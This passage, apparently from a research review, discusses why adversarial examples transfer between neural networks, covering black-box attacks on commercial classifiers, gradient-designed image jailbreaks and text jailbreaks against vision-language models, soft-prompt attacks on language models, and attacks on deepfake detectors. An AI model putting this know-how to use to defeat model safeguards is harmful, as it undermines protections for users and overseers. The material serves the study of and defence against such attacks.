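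Transfer also means that an attacker can fool a network without seeing inside it. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to each of two commercial classifiers, hosted by Amazon and Google, and trained a logistic regression to imitate the answers. Attacks designed against the imitation made the Amazon model misclassify 96.2% of inputs and the Google model 88.9%.

### Architectures that learn the same cues

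Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile cues explain transfer. They reused their next-class images, which look mislabelled to people because only faint perturbations match the labels. The perturbations came from attacks on a ResNet-50, so a network that learns from these images learns cues that the ResNet-50 uses. They trained five architectures on the images and measured how much each had learned from the fragile cues by its accuracy on normal test images. They also trained the same five architectures in the ordinary way and attacked them with adversarial examples designed on a ResNet-50. The architectures that had learned more from the fragile cues were fooled more often.

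All five networks were trained on the same data, so the differences in transfer must come from their architectures. But architecture may matter here because it affects which cues a network learns. With only five architectures, the result could also reflect general similarity to the ResNet-50, which might both help a network learn the ResNet-50's cues and make it easier to fool. Nakkiran's perturbations are better evidence for the role of cues, since they rarely transferred and new networks trained on them learned almost nothing.

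Experiments with adversarially trained networks also suggest that learned cues matter more than architecture. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), attacks built on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those built on ordinary ones, even to other architectures. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that attacks can transfer poorly between two networks of the same architecture if only one is robust. Both results could arise because a robust network ignores many fragile cues. An attack on it would then have to change patterns that most other networks also use, while an attack that changes only fragile cues would have little effect on it.

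Training data also affects transfer through the gradients. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that transfer depends largely on how smooth the network used to create the attack is and how similar its gradients are to the target's. Training the two networks on differently distributed data made their gradients less similar, and attacks transferred less well on average.

### Networks with the same internal geometry

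Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer because features interfere in the same way in different networks. They used their artificial task, in which the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The task and the architecture stayed the same throughout. The researchers varied only which inputs tended to be active together:

- In one version, all inputs were independent.
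- In another, the classes came in pairs, and evidence for both members of a pair appeared together.
- In the last, the classes formed a ring, and evidence for neighbouring classes often appeared together.

For each version, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights, which gave 45 pairs. They measured the similarity of two networks' geometry by listing the cosines between every pair of class directions in each network and computing the correlation between the two lists. The table gives this similarity for networks with six classes in two dimensions.

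| Inputs | Similarity of geometry | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Training tends to arrange features so that those that often occur together interfere as little as possible. When correlations are strong, few arrangements work well, so different networks end up with nearly the same one. When inputs are independent, the class directions can end up in almost any order, so the effects of a perturbation may add up in one network and cancel out in another. The 5% result also shows that sharing an architecture and a task is not enough for attacks to transfer.

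The experiment does not separate a network's geometry from the function it computes. In these networks, evidence for a class enters along nearly the same direction $w_c$ that the network uses to read that class's score. If $s_j$ is the total evidence for class $j$, the score of class $c$ is therefore roughly

$$\sum_j (w_c^\top w_j)\,s_j .$$

Two networks with the same overlaps $w_c^\top w_j$ give nearly the same scores to every input, so any attack on one will work on the other. The result is good evidence that correlations in the data can give networks the same weaknesses, but it does not show that internal geometry has a separate effect.

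Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10 developed similar overlaps between classes from run to run. When training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the class directions were about equally spaced and their order varied between runs. If the overlaps in the last layer were the main reason attacks transfer between models, pretraining should reduce transfer.

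### Images that fool only one model

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. In a common design, a vision network turns the picture into vectors, and a small connector translates these for a language model, which writes the answer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models of this kind. They used gradients to design jailbreaks, which are images that make a model give harmful help it should refuse.

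Every adversarial image worked on the model it was designed for but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision network or language model. Designing one image to fool eight models at once did not help it fool a ninth.

Image jailbreaks transferred only between closely related models. When models began with identical weights and trained on overlapping data, an image designed for one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. Extra training weakened the effect. An image designed for a model after one pass through its training data raised the same model's score after three passes only from about 30% to 40%. An image designed for eight close relatives together transferred strongly to most of the others, but not to a model trained in two stages instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues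 tested models available in 2024 and do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model, while attacks on its internal representation transfer only if the two models' representations line up. Suppose a network computes $f(x)=w^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation. A second network rotates the representation and adjusts its weights to match, so its output is the same for every input. A change to the input then affects both outputs equally. But a change $\delta$ to the representation shifts the first output by $w^\top\delta$ and the second by $w^\top Q\delta$, where $Q$ is the rotation. If the rotation is random and the representation has $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network typically has only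 about $1/\sqrt H$ of its effect on the second, or 1.6% when $H=4{,}096$. That effect is as likely to push the output away from the attacker's goal as toward it.

They tested this on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of the pixels transferred well, while perturbations of the internal layers mostly did not. They found a similar result when they attacked language models with soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed in front of the user's text. The soft prompts did not transfer between independently developed models, whose representations had an average cosine similarity below 0.05, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model, for which the similarity was above 0.9.

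Text jailbreaks also transferred between vision-language models. A text string designed on two models succeeded up to 100% of the time on some of the other 14, but never on others. The difficulty of getting a model to give harmful help therefore cannot explain why image jailbreaks failed.

A picture is an input, but Gupta and colleagues argue that perturbing one acts like changing a representation inside the language model, because each connector translates pictures differently. In support, they found that attacks transferred when they skipped the vision network and the connector and directly optimised the vectors that enter the language model.

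But their own equation implies that a change to the pixels would transfer between any two models that compute the same function, no matter how different their representations are. So when an attack fails to transfer, the models must be responding differently to strange pictures, even if they agree about ordinary ones. Shared labels train every image classifier to connect a given cue with the same class. Vision-language models may have no similar constraint, because ordinary training data does not determine which faint patterns in a picture should lead to a harmful answer.

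Fragile cues can account for both the successes and the failures if transfer requires models to detect the same cues and connect them with the same outputs. Models that share a vision network detect the same cues but may not connect them with the same outputs. Superposition can also account for the results if transfer requires the overlaps between features to affect the models' outputs in the same way. Memorised wrong labels cannot explain transfer between networks trained on separate images unless the same kinds of image are mislabelled in both sets. Random defects cannot explain the successes, although Nakkiran's attack shows that networks also have weaknesses they do not share.

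### Shared data or shared architecture

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) varied data and architecture separately. They trained 60 networks to distinguish manipulated faces from real ones, using every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets. Four of these sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four.

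They designed attacks on each detector with a max-norm budget of 8/255 and tried them on all the others. One attack was a version of AutoAttack. The other, CW-EOT, searches for perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. They isolated each factor by comparing pairs of detectors that matched in the other respects. The table shows how many percentage points each shared factor added to the success rate.

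| What the two detectors shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Both data and architecture therefore contribute to transfer, and which matters more depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same architecture have similar decision boundaries close to each image, while those trained on the same data learn the same fragile cues. A perturbation that must survive shifts and noise probably cannot depend on the exact shape of one network's boundary, which would explain why data matters more for CW-EOT. They did not test this by measuring gradients or representations. The benefit of shared pretraining also suggests that the overlaps in the last layer are not the main reason for transfer, although this task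 has only two classes.

Low average transfer is poor evidence that a model is safe. On average, attacks designed on another detector succeeded only 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. But success reached 64.5% when the researchers counted an image as a success if any attack on it worked, even after they excluded attacks from detectors that had the same architecture as the target or had trained on all of the target's manipulated images. This allowed at least 60 attempts per image, and the remaining detectors could still share the target's pretraining.

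The comparison has two weaknesses. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much transfer varies between runs. Changing the training data also changed the task, because a detector trained on swapped faces learns to detect different features than one trained on edited faces.

Researchers could keep the task the same by adding the fragile cues themselves. They would make two copies of one set of correctly labelled photographs and add a faint pattern to each class, using different patterns in the two copies. They would then train convolutional networks and transformers from scratch on each copy, several times each, and test attacks between every pair of networks, with random noise of the same size as a control. If attacks transferred better between different architectures trained on the same patterns than between identical architectures trained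 on different ones, shared data would matter more than shared design. Some attacks would probably transfer between all the networks because both copies would still contain the photographs' natural cues, so researchers would need to compare transfer rates across pairs.
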